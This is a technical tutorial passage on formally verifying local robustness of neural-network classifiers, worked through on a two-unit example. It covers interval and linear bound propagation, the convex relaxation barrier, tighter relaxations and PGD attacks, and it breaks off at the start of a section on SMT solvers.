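# Formal verification of local robustness in neural networks and its use in repair

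## What it means for a network to be locally robust

A classifier is locally robust at a particular input if it gives that input and every input within a stated distance the same, correct class. Formal verification proves this for all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance, whereas testing checks only some of them. Most of the research concerns neural networks. They learn their behaviour from examples, so there is no hand-written program to review, and a small change to an input can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveys 39 works that propose an algorithm or a tool for proving robustness, the earliest from 2010. Related work on repair starts from the cases where the proof fails and changes the network until the property holds, either by training it further or by editing its weights directly.

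### A small classifier

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. In much of the verification literature, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called a "logit" in many papers, and the network assigns the input to the class with the highest score.

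The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, and is small enough to work through by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score of class A = 1
- score of class B = h1 + h2

Class A's score is a bias of 1, with zero weight on both hidden units. Class B's score is the sum of the two hidden units. At the input (0, 0) both hidden units are zero, so A has the higher score, 1 to 0, and we take A to be the correct class there.

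Moving the input far enough to the right makes class B win. In a large image classifier, the move that changes the class can be too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that the network misclassifies it. Meng and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering these inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues with a systematic way of producing them. People want proofs of local robustness mainly because adversarial examples exist, although the property also covers harmless noise of the same size.

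### The ball, the margin and the property

"Slightly" needs a number, and the number needs a way of measuring distance. The usual choice is a norm, a function that maps the difference between two inputs to a single non-negative size. The norms in common use disagree about what counts as a large change:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single input feature. Under it, altering every pixel of an image a little is a small change.
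- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, which accumulates the changes across features.
- ℓ0 is the number of features that differ, however much each of them differs. (It is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)

Moving the small network's input from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.6) is a change of 0.6 in ℓ∞, about 0.85 in ℓ2, and 2 in ℓ0.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε, the radius, of a given centre. With two input features, the ℓ∞ ball is a filled square with sides of length 2ε, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ0 ball of radius 1 is a cross made of the two lines through the centre parallel to the axes. The ℓ∞ ball is by far the most common in verification. Meng and colleagues attribute this to an early attack method whose strength parameter limits the ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ∞ ball is also easy to write down as separate lower and upper bounds on each input feature.

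Choosing the radius requires judgement about the application. A proof for a very small radius provides little information about how the network behaves in use. If the radius is very large, the ball includes inputs that belong to another class, and a robust network would misclassify them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that the sensible radius also varies from input to input, because a network should tolerate less change to a point near the true border between two classes than to a point deep inside one. It is also contested whether a norm ball of any radius is the right requirement.

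The margin at an input is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. With it, local robustness at a centre c with radius ε becomes a single statement:

for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, margin(x) ≥ 0.

An input in the ball with a negative margin is a counterexample, and one is enough to make the statement false. Equivalently, one can find the smallest margin in the ball and check its sign. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) state the problem this way in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, as a minimisation over the inputs in the ball and the other classes.

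Published definitions differ on two small points. Some treat a tie between two scores as a failure. Here a tie passes, as it does in *No Soundness in the Real World* by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), which appends a layer of score differences to the network and requires every difference to be at least zero. The second point, which matters more in practice, is what each input's class is compared with. Katz and colleagues compare it with the class the network gives the centre, whereas Kaulen and colleagues compare it with the true label. A network that gives an image and everything near it the same wrong class is robust at that image under the first definition, but not under the second, which is used from here on, because the centre itself is misclassified.

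### The exact radius of the example

The small network's margin is 1 − h1 − h2. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε centred at (0, 0), x1 and x2 each range from −ε to ε. The aim is to find the largest value of h1 + h2 in this ball.

For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. Put a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, so that a + b = 2·x1. Then h1 + h2 is the largest of

0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1.

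None of these can exceed 2ε inside the ball, and the last equals 2ε whenever x1 = ε. The maximum is therefore 2ε, so the smallest margin in the ball is 1 − 2ε. The margin takes this value at every point on the right-hand edge of the square, including the corners.

So the property holds for every radius up to 0.5 and fails for every larger one. At ε = 0.5 the smallest margin is zero, a tie, which still satisfies the property. At ε = 0.6 it is −0.2. The corner (0.6, 0.6) is a counterexample because h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0 there, so class B wins 1.2 to 1. The point (0.6, 0) is another, with h1 = h2 = 0.6. On the left-hand edge of the same square, both hidden units are zero and the margin is 1, the same as at the centre.

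The limit can differ under other norms. For this network, the ℓ2 ball gives the same limit of 0.5, because the nearest point on the class boundary is (0.5, 0), directly to the right of the original input. Under ℓ0, the property already fails at radius 1 unless the inputs are restricted in some other way, since changing x1 alone to 0.6 is enough to change the class.

### Testing, and robustness everywhere at once

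Suppose somebody had tested the network instead, at radius 0.51. The property is false there, but the inputs that violate it lie in a thin strip along the right-hand edge that covers about one per cent of the square. A hundred test points drawn at random from the square would all miss the strip more than a third of the time. A search that followed the scores uphill would find it immediately in this case, and such searches are the standard way of attacking large networks. They are heuristic, though, and Kaulen and colleagues point out that an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) write in *CAMUS* that, for self-driving cars, tests can at best give a statistical bound on how often failures occur. A proof of robustness rules out any violation within the ball, though it doesn't cover inputs beyond it.

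Local robustness covers only one ball, so a proof at one photograph does not carry over to the next. Girard-Satabin and colleagues define the natural global version, in which any two inputs within ε of each other must receive the same class, but call its verification intractable. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that hardly any classifier has this property, because inputs on either side of a class boundary lie arbitrarily close together. In the small network, (0.49, 0) belongs to class A and (0.51, 0) to class B, and they are 0.02 apart. Only a classifier with a gap between its classes, where either answer counts as acceptable, could satisfy the global property.

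Katz and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing scores instead of classes. Their definition of global robustness requires that, whenever two inputs in a region are within a distance δ, each class's score differs between them by less than a stated tolerance. The small network satisfies this everywhere for any tolerance above 2δ, because moving the input by δ in ℓ∞ changes class B's score by at most 2δ and never changes class A's. The two points on either side of the boundary therefore don't violate the definition. Global robustness is harder to verify because neither input is fixed. A verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once, over a much wider range of inputs. In 2017 their tool, Reluplex, could handle networks of several hundred units for local robustness and a few dozen for global robustness.

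They also tried a compromise, with a fixed centre and a tolerance on the scores, on a network from a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They tested five arbitrarily chosen centres with a radius of 0.018. Three passed with a tolerance of 0.01, four with 0.02 and all five with 0.03. The network was the same in every run, so a verdict can depend on the numbers chosen for the specification.

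Other definitions limit the output's rate of change. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) compares several, including Lipschitz robustness, which requires the output to move by at most a constant L times the distance the input moves. This is stronger than a fixed limit on the change in output, because it also constrains the smallest perturbations. The class-based local property is weaker than any of these in one respect, because the scores may change by any amount inside the ball, provided that the correct class still has the highest score.

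### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier takes a network and a property and returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the property holds throughout the ball. "Violated" means the verifier has found a counterexample. "Unknown" covers everything else, including timeouts. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes these verdicts as 1, −1 and 0. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but accepting a "proved" verdict depends on trusting the verifier's reasoning and arithmetic.

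A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "proved" or "violated". Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that returned "unknown" for every network would be sound. Completeness alone is worse, because a program that returned "proved" for every network would be complete but would certify networks that violate the property.

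For the small network with ε = 0.4, the true smallest margin is 0.2. A fast, approximate verifier might show only that the margin is at least −0.6. That bound is correct, but it neither proves that the network is robust nor provides a counterexample, so a sound verifier must return "unknown". A complete verifier would have to continue until it found a proof. Exact answers can take a lot of computation on large networks, so most practical tools start with fast, approximate bounds like this one.

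"Complete" has a second meaning in the literature. Szász and colleagues use it in the logician's sense, for a verifier that returns "true" for every property that is true. They observe that a plain search for adversarial examples is complete in this sense if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, since it will then be right about every robust network, though wrong about some non-robust ones. For sound verifiers the two meanings are nearly the same, because if a sound verifier proves every true property, then any property it finishes checking without a proof must be false.

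*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial, notes that different communities use "robustness", "verification" and "certification" inconsistently, and proposes a distinction between the last two. Verification determines whether the property holds at a given radius, while certification takes only an input and returns some positive radius at which the classifier is robust there. At (0, 0) in the small network, any positive radius up to 0.5 would be a valid certificate. Katz and colleagues suggest finding a radius by running a verifier repeatedly in a binary search. The network fails at 0.6, passes at 0.3 and 0.45, and fails at 0.525, so the search narrows towards 0.5.

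Researchers summarize a whole network's robustness with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at a fixed radius. At radius zero, this is ordinary accuracy. At any larger radius, it can underestimate the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust, because an input with the verdict "unknown" counts as a failure even if the network is robust there.

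### How a tool receives the property

In practice, the network and the property are stored in separate files. The network is usually in ONNX, an open format for exchanging trained models between software packages. The property is in VNN-LIB, a small language for writing logical conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the two are kept separate so that a tool can verify the same model file that will be deployed, not a translation of it.

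The part that surprises newcomers is that the property file describes a counterexample. It contains the bounds of the ball together with the negation of what one hopes to prove, and the tool looks for an input that meets all the conditions at once. For the small network at ε = 0.6, with X holding the two inputs and Y the scores of A and B in that order, the conditions in version 2.0 of the language look like this, after a line that gives the version:

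```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -0.6))
(assert (<= X[0,0]  0.6))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -0.6))
(assert (<= X[0,1]  0.6))
(assert (>  Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

The last line requires class B's score to exceed class A's. If some input meets every condition, such as (0.6, 0.6) here, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample to the property. If the four bounds use 0.5 in place of 0.6, no input meets every condition, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved. The choice between ">" and ">=" in the last line determines whether a tie counts as a violation. With ">=", the point (0.5, 0) would satisfy the query at radius 0.5, and the property would be violated.

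With more than two classes, the last condition becomes a disjunction, which holds if any other class scores higher than the correct one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), gives this as the required form for robustness in the field's annual contest, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and none for an "unknown" or a timeout, and it loses 150 for a wrong verdict.

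Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, present the output condition as the safe zone, outside which verification fails, rather than using the negated reading. The two conventions give opposite results on the same file. Suppose an engineer wrote the safe condition for the small network, that A's score is at least B's, and passed it to a tool that expects the condition to describe counterexamples. The centre (0, 0) would satisfy it at every radius, so the tool would report a violation however robust the network was. Version 1.0 of the language had no formal semantics to settle which reading was correct. In December 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version with formal semantics, under which a query is satisfiable exactly when some input makes all the assertions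 true. The new version also allows several networks in one query, including two declared equal to each other, as a global property needs.

The word "real" in the declarations permits the tool to treat the network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed program will compute with rounded numbers. Roy and colleagues made this permission explicit because many existing tools already treated networks this way implicitly, and a proof about real numbers may not hold for the deployed program.

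### A question about a finished network, or a requirement on a new one

The simplest use of such a query is to help someone decide whether to rely on a network as it stands, with no intention of changing it. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) does this for two small networks in a space application, each of which reads a histogram and classifies one type of anomaly. Each network has a single layer of ten ReLU units, which is small enough that the verifier, Marabou, always reaches a conclusive result.

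The same query can also serve as a requirement for a new network. Katz and colleagues mention in passing that developers may retrain a network whose robustness is too low. For the small network at ε = 0.6, the requirement is to find new weights for which the smallest margin in the square is at least zero. Raising class A's constant score from 1 to 1.2 is enough, because the smallest margin becomes 1.2 − 2ε, which is zero at ε = 0.6. But the new constant applies everywhere. The network used to assign the point (0.3, 0.8), which lies outside the square, to class B by 1.1 to 1, and it now assigns that point to class A. If B was the right answer there, the change has fixed one failure and introduced another, and the verifier would still return "proved" because it checks only the square.

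## Looking for counterexamples and computing safe bounds

Most verifiers search for a counterexample before trying to prove that none exists, because the search takes little compute and a single counterexample settles the query. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. It first runs a gradient-based attack, then computes fast approximate bounds in one pass. If neither gives an answer, it splits the ball into smaller pieces and tries again on each.

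### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It starts at a point in the ball, usually a random one, and repeats the step

x ← P(x − η · sign(∇margin(x))).

Here ∇margin(x) is the gradient, which gives the slope of the margin in each input feature, and η is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every feature with a non-zero slope moves by η in the direction that lowers the margin. If the step leaves the ball, the projection P moves the point to the nearest point in the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, P clips each feature to within ε of the centre. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε from the centre.

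On the small network with ε = 0.6, the attack starts at (0.1, 0.05) and takes steps of 0.2. Both hidden units are active there, so the margin is 1 − 2·x1 and its gradient is (−2, 0). The attack moves to (0.3, 0.05), then to (0.5, 0.05), where the two classes tie, and then to (0.7, 0.05), which the projection moves back to (0.6, 0.05). The margin at that point is −0.2, so it is a counterexample and the attack stops.

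An attack that starts at (−0.3, 0.1) never moves, because both hidden units are off, the margin is 1 at every nearby point, and the gradient is zero. The same happens throughout the left-hand quarter of the square. It also happens at the centre, where both ReLU inputs are exactly zero, because common software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero. Attack tools therefore use many random starts. Ten random starts would all land in the left-hand quarter only about once in a million runs, but in a large network a search can get stuck in many more ways, including at points where every small step raises the margin although a violation lies further away.

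An attack that finds no misclassified input does not prove that none exists. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how often attacks miss such inputs by running PGD and an exact solver on the same networks for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. On one network at radius 0.2, PGD found a misclassified input in the ball for 33.85% of the test images, while the exact solver established that the true share was 36.33%, so PGD missed about one test image in forty. The attack's result still gives an upper bound on the share of images that any sound verifier can prove robust, since robustness does not hold at an image where an attack has succeeded.

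### Intervals

If the attack fails, the verifier needs a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. An incomplete verifier computes one by minimising the margin over a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that every true behaviour of the network satisfies. The relaxation may also allow behaviours that the network never shows, so its minimum can be lower than the true one but never higher. A minimum of zero or more therefore proves that the network is robust in the ball, while a negative minimum leaves the verdict at "unknown".

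Interval bound propagation is the simplest version. It carries a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every unit forward through the network. For a layer that computes z = W·x + b, let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then

lower limit of z = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b,

upper limit of z = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b.

To find the smallest possible sum, we multiply each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit. The ReLU function never decreases, so if its input lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

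At the last layer, bounding the margin directly can give a tighter result than bounding each score and subtracting. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan et al., 2026) does this for each rival class by replacing the last layer's weights with the correct class's weights minus the rival's. A hidden unit that raises both scores equally then cancels out, whereas separate bounds would count it at its lowest value in the correct class's score and at its highest in the rival's.

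For the small network at ε = 0.4, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −0.8 to 0.8. Each hidden unit therefore lies between 0 and 0.8, class B's score is at most 1.6, and the margin is at least −0.6, while its true minimum is 0.2. The interval bound is loose because it treats the two hidden units as independent. The first reaches 0.8 only at (0.4, 0.4) and the second only at (0.4, −0.4), so no input maximizes both. For a general radius ε, the interval bound is 1 − 4ε, so this method proves the property up to a radius of 1/4.

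### The triangle

To do better, a verifier has to remember how a unit's output depends on its input. Let z be the input of a ReLU and h its output, with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. Both cases are exactly linear. An unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, has a bent graph, and the standard relaxation replaces the bend with three inequalities:

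- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. The three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Salman and colleagues credit this relaxation to Ehlers (2017). The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle includes values up to −l·u/(u − l). Narrower limits on z make the triangle smaller, so good bounds on early layers improve the bounds on every later layer.

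In the small network at ε = 0.4, both units have l = −0.8 and u = 0.8, and the upper face is h ≤ z/2 + 0.4. Adding the two upper faces gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 0.8 = x1 + 0.8 ≤ 1.2.

The margin is therefore at least −0.2. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because x2 enters z1 and z2 with opposite signs and cancels. At radius ε the bound is 1 − 3ε, which certifies radii up to 1/3, so the verdict at 0.4 is still "unknown".

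### Carrying lines back to the input

Replacing the ReLUs with triangles turns finding the smallest margin into a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. Solvers can handle linear programs exactly, but verifying a large network means solving a great many of them. The verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly avoid the solver by using backward linear bound propagation, which keeps only one lower line and one upper line for each unit.

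Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a constant, λ·h + d. To bound it from below, replace each unstable unit j according to the sign of its coefficient:

- if λj ≥ 0, replace hj with the lower line αj·zj, for some slope αj between 0 and 1;
- if λj < 0, replace hj with the upper line uj(zj − lj)/(uj − lj).

Every replacement can only lower the total, so the result is still a valid lower bound. It is now linear in z, and z is itself a linear function of the layer before, so substituting W·h + b for z gives a weighted sum of that earlier layer. Repeating the two steps leads back to the input and ends with a single linear function,

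margin(x) ≥ a·x + d for every x in the ball.

The minimum of a linear function over a norm ball has a closed form. With centre c, radius ε and norm ℓp, it is

a·c + d − ε‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Inside an ℓp ball of radius ε, the most a·x can drop from its value at the center is ε‖a‖q, where ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. For an ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute coefficients, because the worst input moves every feature by the full ε in the direction opposite to its coefficient's sign. For an ℓ2 ball, the dual norm is also ℓ2.

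In the small network the margin is 1 − h1 − h2. Both coefficients are negative, so the bound uses the upper line for both units, which gives margin ≥ 0.2 − x1. With a = (−1, 0), d = 0.2 and the centre at zero, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, the same as before. For the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, the coefficients of z1 and z2 (1 and ±1) have an ℓ2 norm of √2, so z1 and z2 each range over about ±0.57 instead of ±0.8. This lowers the upper lines, and the bound becomes about 0.43 − x1, with a minimum of about 0.03. One pass therefore proves the property on the disc of radius 0.4, but not on the square.

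The lines for each unit depend on its limits l and u, so the verifier has to compute those first. The simple method that gives the tightest limits is to treat each hidden unit as the output and run the same backward procedure on it, working layer by layer from the first. Salman and colleagues note that the total time then grows with the square of the number of layers. According to Li and colleagues, a single backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and many passes can run in parallel.

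### Choosing the lower slopes

An unstable unit's limits fix its upper line, but the lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. Early methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ gave it the same slope as the upper line. One set of coefficients then serves for both the lower and the upper bound, a practical advantage that Song and colleagues use. DeepPoly and one version of CROWN use slope 0 if |l| ≥ |u| and slope 1 otherwise. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that this choice minimises the area between the two lines.

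The smallest-area rule is a reasonable guess that ignores how later layers use the unit. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and a later layer computes ReLU(x) − x/2, whose true minimum is 0, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with a lower line αx gives the bound (α − 1/2)·x, whose minimum over the interval is −|α − 1/2|. The area rule sets α to 0 or 1, both of which give −0.5, while α = 1/2 gives the true minimum of 0.

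α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient steps on the final bound. This works because the backward pass consists of differentiable operations, and every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far. The cost is a few more backward passes. A badly chosen slope can do worse than intervals. With slope 1 on both hidden units of the small network, class B's score has a lower bound of 2·x1, or −0.8 at worst, although intervals show at once that it is never negative. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues guard against this in their experiments by keeping the better of the linear and interval bounds at every unit.

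Optimising the slopes cannot improve the bound on the small network's margin. Both hidden units have negative coefficients in the margin, so the calculation uses only the upper lines, which have no free parameter. The full linear program gives no better bound. Its worst case is the input (0.4, 0) with h1 = h2 = 0.6. Each unit's triangle allows h up to 0.6 when z = 0.4. In the actual network, each unit outputs 0.4 at that input, and the margin is 0.2.

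### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 several groups had built verifiers on relaxations of this kind. Some worked on the minimisation directly, and others worked on its dual, a companion problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound. Salman and colleagues brought these methods into one framework and proved that, for ReLUs and most other common units, both approaches have the same best bound. For ReLU networks, that bound is the optimum of the linear program with a triangle at every unstable unit. No method in the framework can give a tighter bound, and they called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

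Nobody knew how much the barrier limited verification in practice, because reaching it requires solving two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. Salman and colleagues solved them all on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with those of a fast one-pass method by Wong and Kolter, PGD, and an exact solver based on integer programming with a one-hour limit. The results below are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained in three different ways. They are percentages of all MNIST test images, including those the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

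| Training | Radius | Violated, found by PGD | Violated, found by exact solver | Not proved by exact solver | Not proved by optimal linear program | Not proved by one-pass method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On the one-pass bounds | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

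For the ordinary network, solving every linear program to optimality instead of using the fast method reduced the unproved share by about ten percentage points, to 65.70%. The exact solver often ran out of time, so some of those images may have counterexamples. But it proved robustness for at least 17% of the test images at which the optimal linear program could not, and these failures are certainly due to the relaxation. For the network trained on verified bounds, the exact solver always finished, and the relaxation increased the unproved share by less than three percentage points.

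A second experiment measured the largest radius at which each method could prove robustness, using ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on attacks, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample. The factor was below 1.5 for networks trained on the bounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was between 1.5 and 2 for all the networks. The sample is small, and because PGD may overestimate the true radius, these factors may overstate the gap between the certified and true radii. For the small network, whose true radius we know, the factor is exactly 1.5.

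The result applies to a single pass over the whole ball. Splitting the ball or the unstable units into cases makes the triangles smaller and avoids the barrier, but it requires many more passes. Salman and colleagues suggested splitting as one way forward. The other ways use a tighter relaxation.

### Tighter relaxations

The triangle loses information because it bounds each unit separately. In the small network, a joint constraint, h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8, would exclude the false worst case at (0.4, 0) and raise the bound on the margin from −0.2 to the true value of 0.2. A verifier can find this constraint by checking the four on/off combinations of the two units, which give the same four expressions as the earlier calculation of the exact radius. For a general radius ε, the constraint is h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε, which certifies the full radius of 1/2.

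Multi-neuron relaxations use such constraints on groups of units. The verifier kPoly, by Singh and colleagues, did this in 2019 for groups of units in the same layer. This is difficult because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the width of the layer, and the number of on/off combinations grows quickly with the size of the group.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that the triangle can be improved without grouping units. The triangle relates a unit's output to its total input z, and so forgets which of the unit's inputs made z large. They instead computed the tightest convex relaxation of the output in terms of all those inputs, each with its own interval. For a unit ReLU(w·x + b), call the end of input i's interval that makes wi·xi smallest its low end, and the other its high end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of w·x + b with the inputs in I at their low ends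 and the rest at their high ends. Take any set I with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and any further input k that would make this value negative if it moved to its low end as well. Then

h ≤ Σ wi(xi − lowi) + ℓ(I)·(xk − lowk)/(highk − lowk),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. These inequalities, with h ≥ 0, h ≥ w·x + b and the limits on the inputs, describe the relaxation exactly.

For the first hidden unit of the small network at ε = 0.4, the formula gives two upper faces, h1 ≤ x1 + 0.4 and h1 ≤ x2 + 0.4. The triangle's upper face is their average. For the second unit, the formula gives h2 ≤ x1 + 0.4 and h2 ≤ 0.4 − x2. Adding the two faces that contain x2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.8, so here the method recovers the joint constraint from two separate units. It won't always recover joint constraints, because in deeper layers a unit's inputs depend on each other and the method uses only their intervals.

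A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many of these faces. But given a candidate solution, finding the face it violates most takes only linear time, so a verifier can add faces as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers this way. OptC2V adds the new faces to the linear program in three rounds. FastC2V uses backward propagation and replaces an upper line with one of the new faces where this looks likely to help. They tested both on the first 1,000 images of each test set, leaving out the misclassified ones, and took the kPoly results from the kPoly paper. The table gives the number of images each method proved robust. The first two networks are named for their number of layers and units per layer.

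| Method | MNIST, 6x100 | MNIST, 9x200 | MNIST, large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 652 | 359 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 307 | 743 | 373 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 392 | 691 | 390 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 528 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| No attack succeeded | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

On the 6x100 network, FastC2V proved more images robust than the triangle program did and took 8.7 seconds per image instead of 50.5. A method that uses one well-chosen upper face can therefore prove more than one that finds an exact optimum over a worse relaxation, although the triangle program proved more than FastC2V on the large convolutional network. OptC2V proved more images than the triangle program on all four networks, and kPoly did on all but the large convolutional one, where it proved slightly fewer. On 6x100,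 OptC2V and kPoly each proved more than twice as many images as the triangle program, but only about half of those that had survived the attack (100 random starts of 20 steps each). The experiment could not determine how many of the remaining 400 or so are robust.

Semidefinite relaxations are another way to capture the interaction between units. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed one in 2018 that starts from an exact description of the ReLU by the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The relaxation replaces each product of variables in the last condition with a new variable. It requires the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, which ensures that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables is non-negative when written with the new variables.

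This is enough to prove the property for the small network at ε = 0.4. Let S = h1 + h2 and D = h1 − h2. Adding the product conditions for the two units gives

S² + D² = 2·x1·S + 2·x2·D.

Since (x2 − D)² ≥ 0, the last term is at most x2² + D². Therefore S² ≤ 2·x1·S + x2² ≤ 2εS + ε², so S ≤ (1 + √2)ε. The argument uses only inequalities that the relaxation preserves, and this is the best bound the relaxation can give here. At ε = 0.4 the margin is at least about 0.03. The largest radius the method certifies is about 0.41, compared with 1/3 for the triangle relaxation and a true value of 1/2.

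Salman and colleagues observe that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one, for instance when a layer has only one unit. In 2019 they saw no clear way to extend the semidefinite method beyond ReLUs, for example to max-pooling. Semidefinite programming also takes a lot of computation, and Li and colleagues list it among the approaches that typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

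Cost is the usual objection to multi-neuron relaxations as well, and recent work tries to reduce it by using them selectively. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint constraints for only two or three units at a time and use single-unit relaxations for the rest of the network. They choose the units with a score adapted from the rules that verifiers use to decide where to split, on the reasoning that both tasks need the units whose relaxation does the most damage. Each constraint has the form

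Σ ek(hk − sk·zk) ≤ t,

where sk is the slope of the unit's upper or lower line and each ek is −1, 0 or 1, with at least two of them non-zero. For a given choice of slopes, this makes 4 constraints for a pair of units and 20 for a triple. To find t, the method computes a bound for each on/off combination of the chosen units and keeps the weakest. In the small network at ε = 0.4, with both ek equal to 1 and the upper slopes of 1/2, the left-hand side is h1 + h2 − x1. The two triangle faces show only that this is at most 0.8. All four combinations give 0.4, so h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 0.4 ≤ 0.8, and the gap closes again.

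Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, where it replaces only the first round of bounds, before any splitting. They ran 344 robustness queries on six MNIST networks with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou proved robustness or found a counterexample on 301 queries with partial multi-neuron bounds, 202 with DeepPoly bounds, and 94 with a version that computes joint constraints for nearly all units. Much of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 units, where the counts were 98, 33 and 0 out of 100. On another network, the version with joint constraints for nearly all units did best, solving all 36 queries against 29 for the partial version. DeepPoly was usually faster on easy queries, because the extra constraints took time and were not needed.

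These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the queries limit how far the scores may move rather than which class scores highest, and none of the six networks uses only ordinary ReLUs. Shmuel and Katz also built the version with constraints nearly everywhere themselves, from the same parts as the partial one, so its poor result is weak evidence of how kPoly or its successors would have done on the same queries.

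## Deciding the property exactly with SMT solvers and integer programming

A complete verifier has to settle the queries that fast bounds leave at "unknown". It can do this because a ReLU network becomes affine once we fix the on/off state of every ReLU. For the small network's four combinations of states, the scores of class B and their largest values at ε = 0.4 are:

| First unit | Second unit | Score of class B | Largest value at ε = 0.4 |
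|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 0.8 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 0.8 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 0.8 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Class B needs more than 1 to win, so the property holds. Each row is a single linear program, but a network with n unstable units can have up to 2ⁿ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of the rows.

### Satisfiability modulo theories

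A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula and looks for true/false values of its variables that make the formula true. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) lets those variables stand for statements in some other theory, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers.

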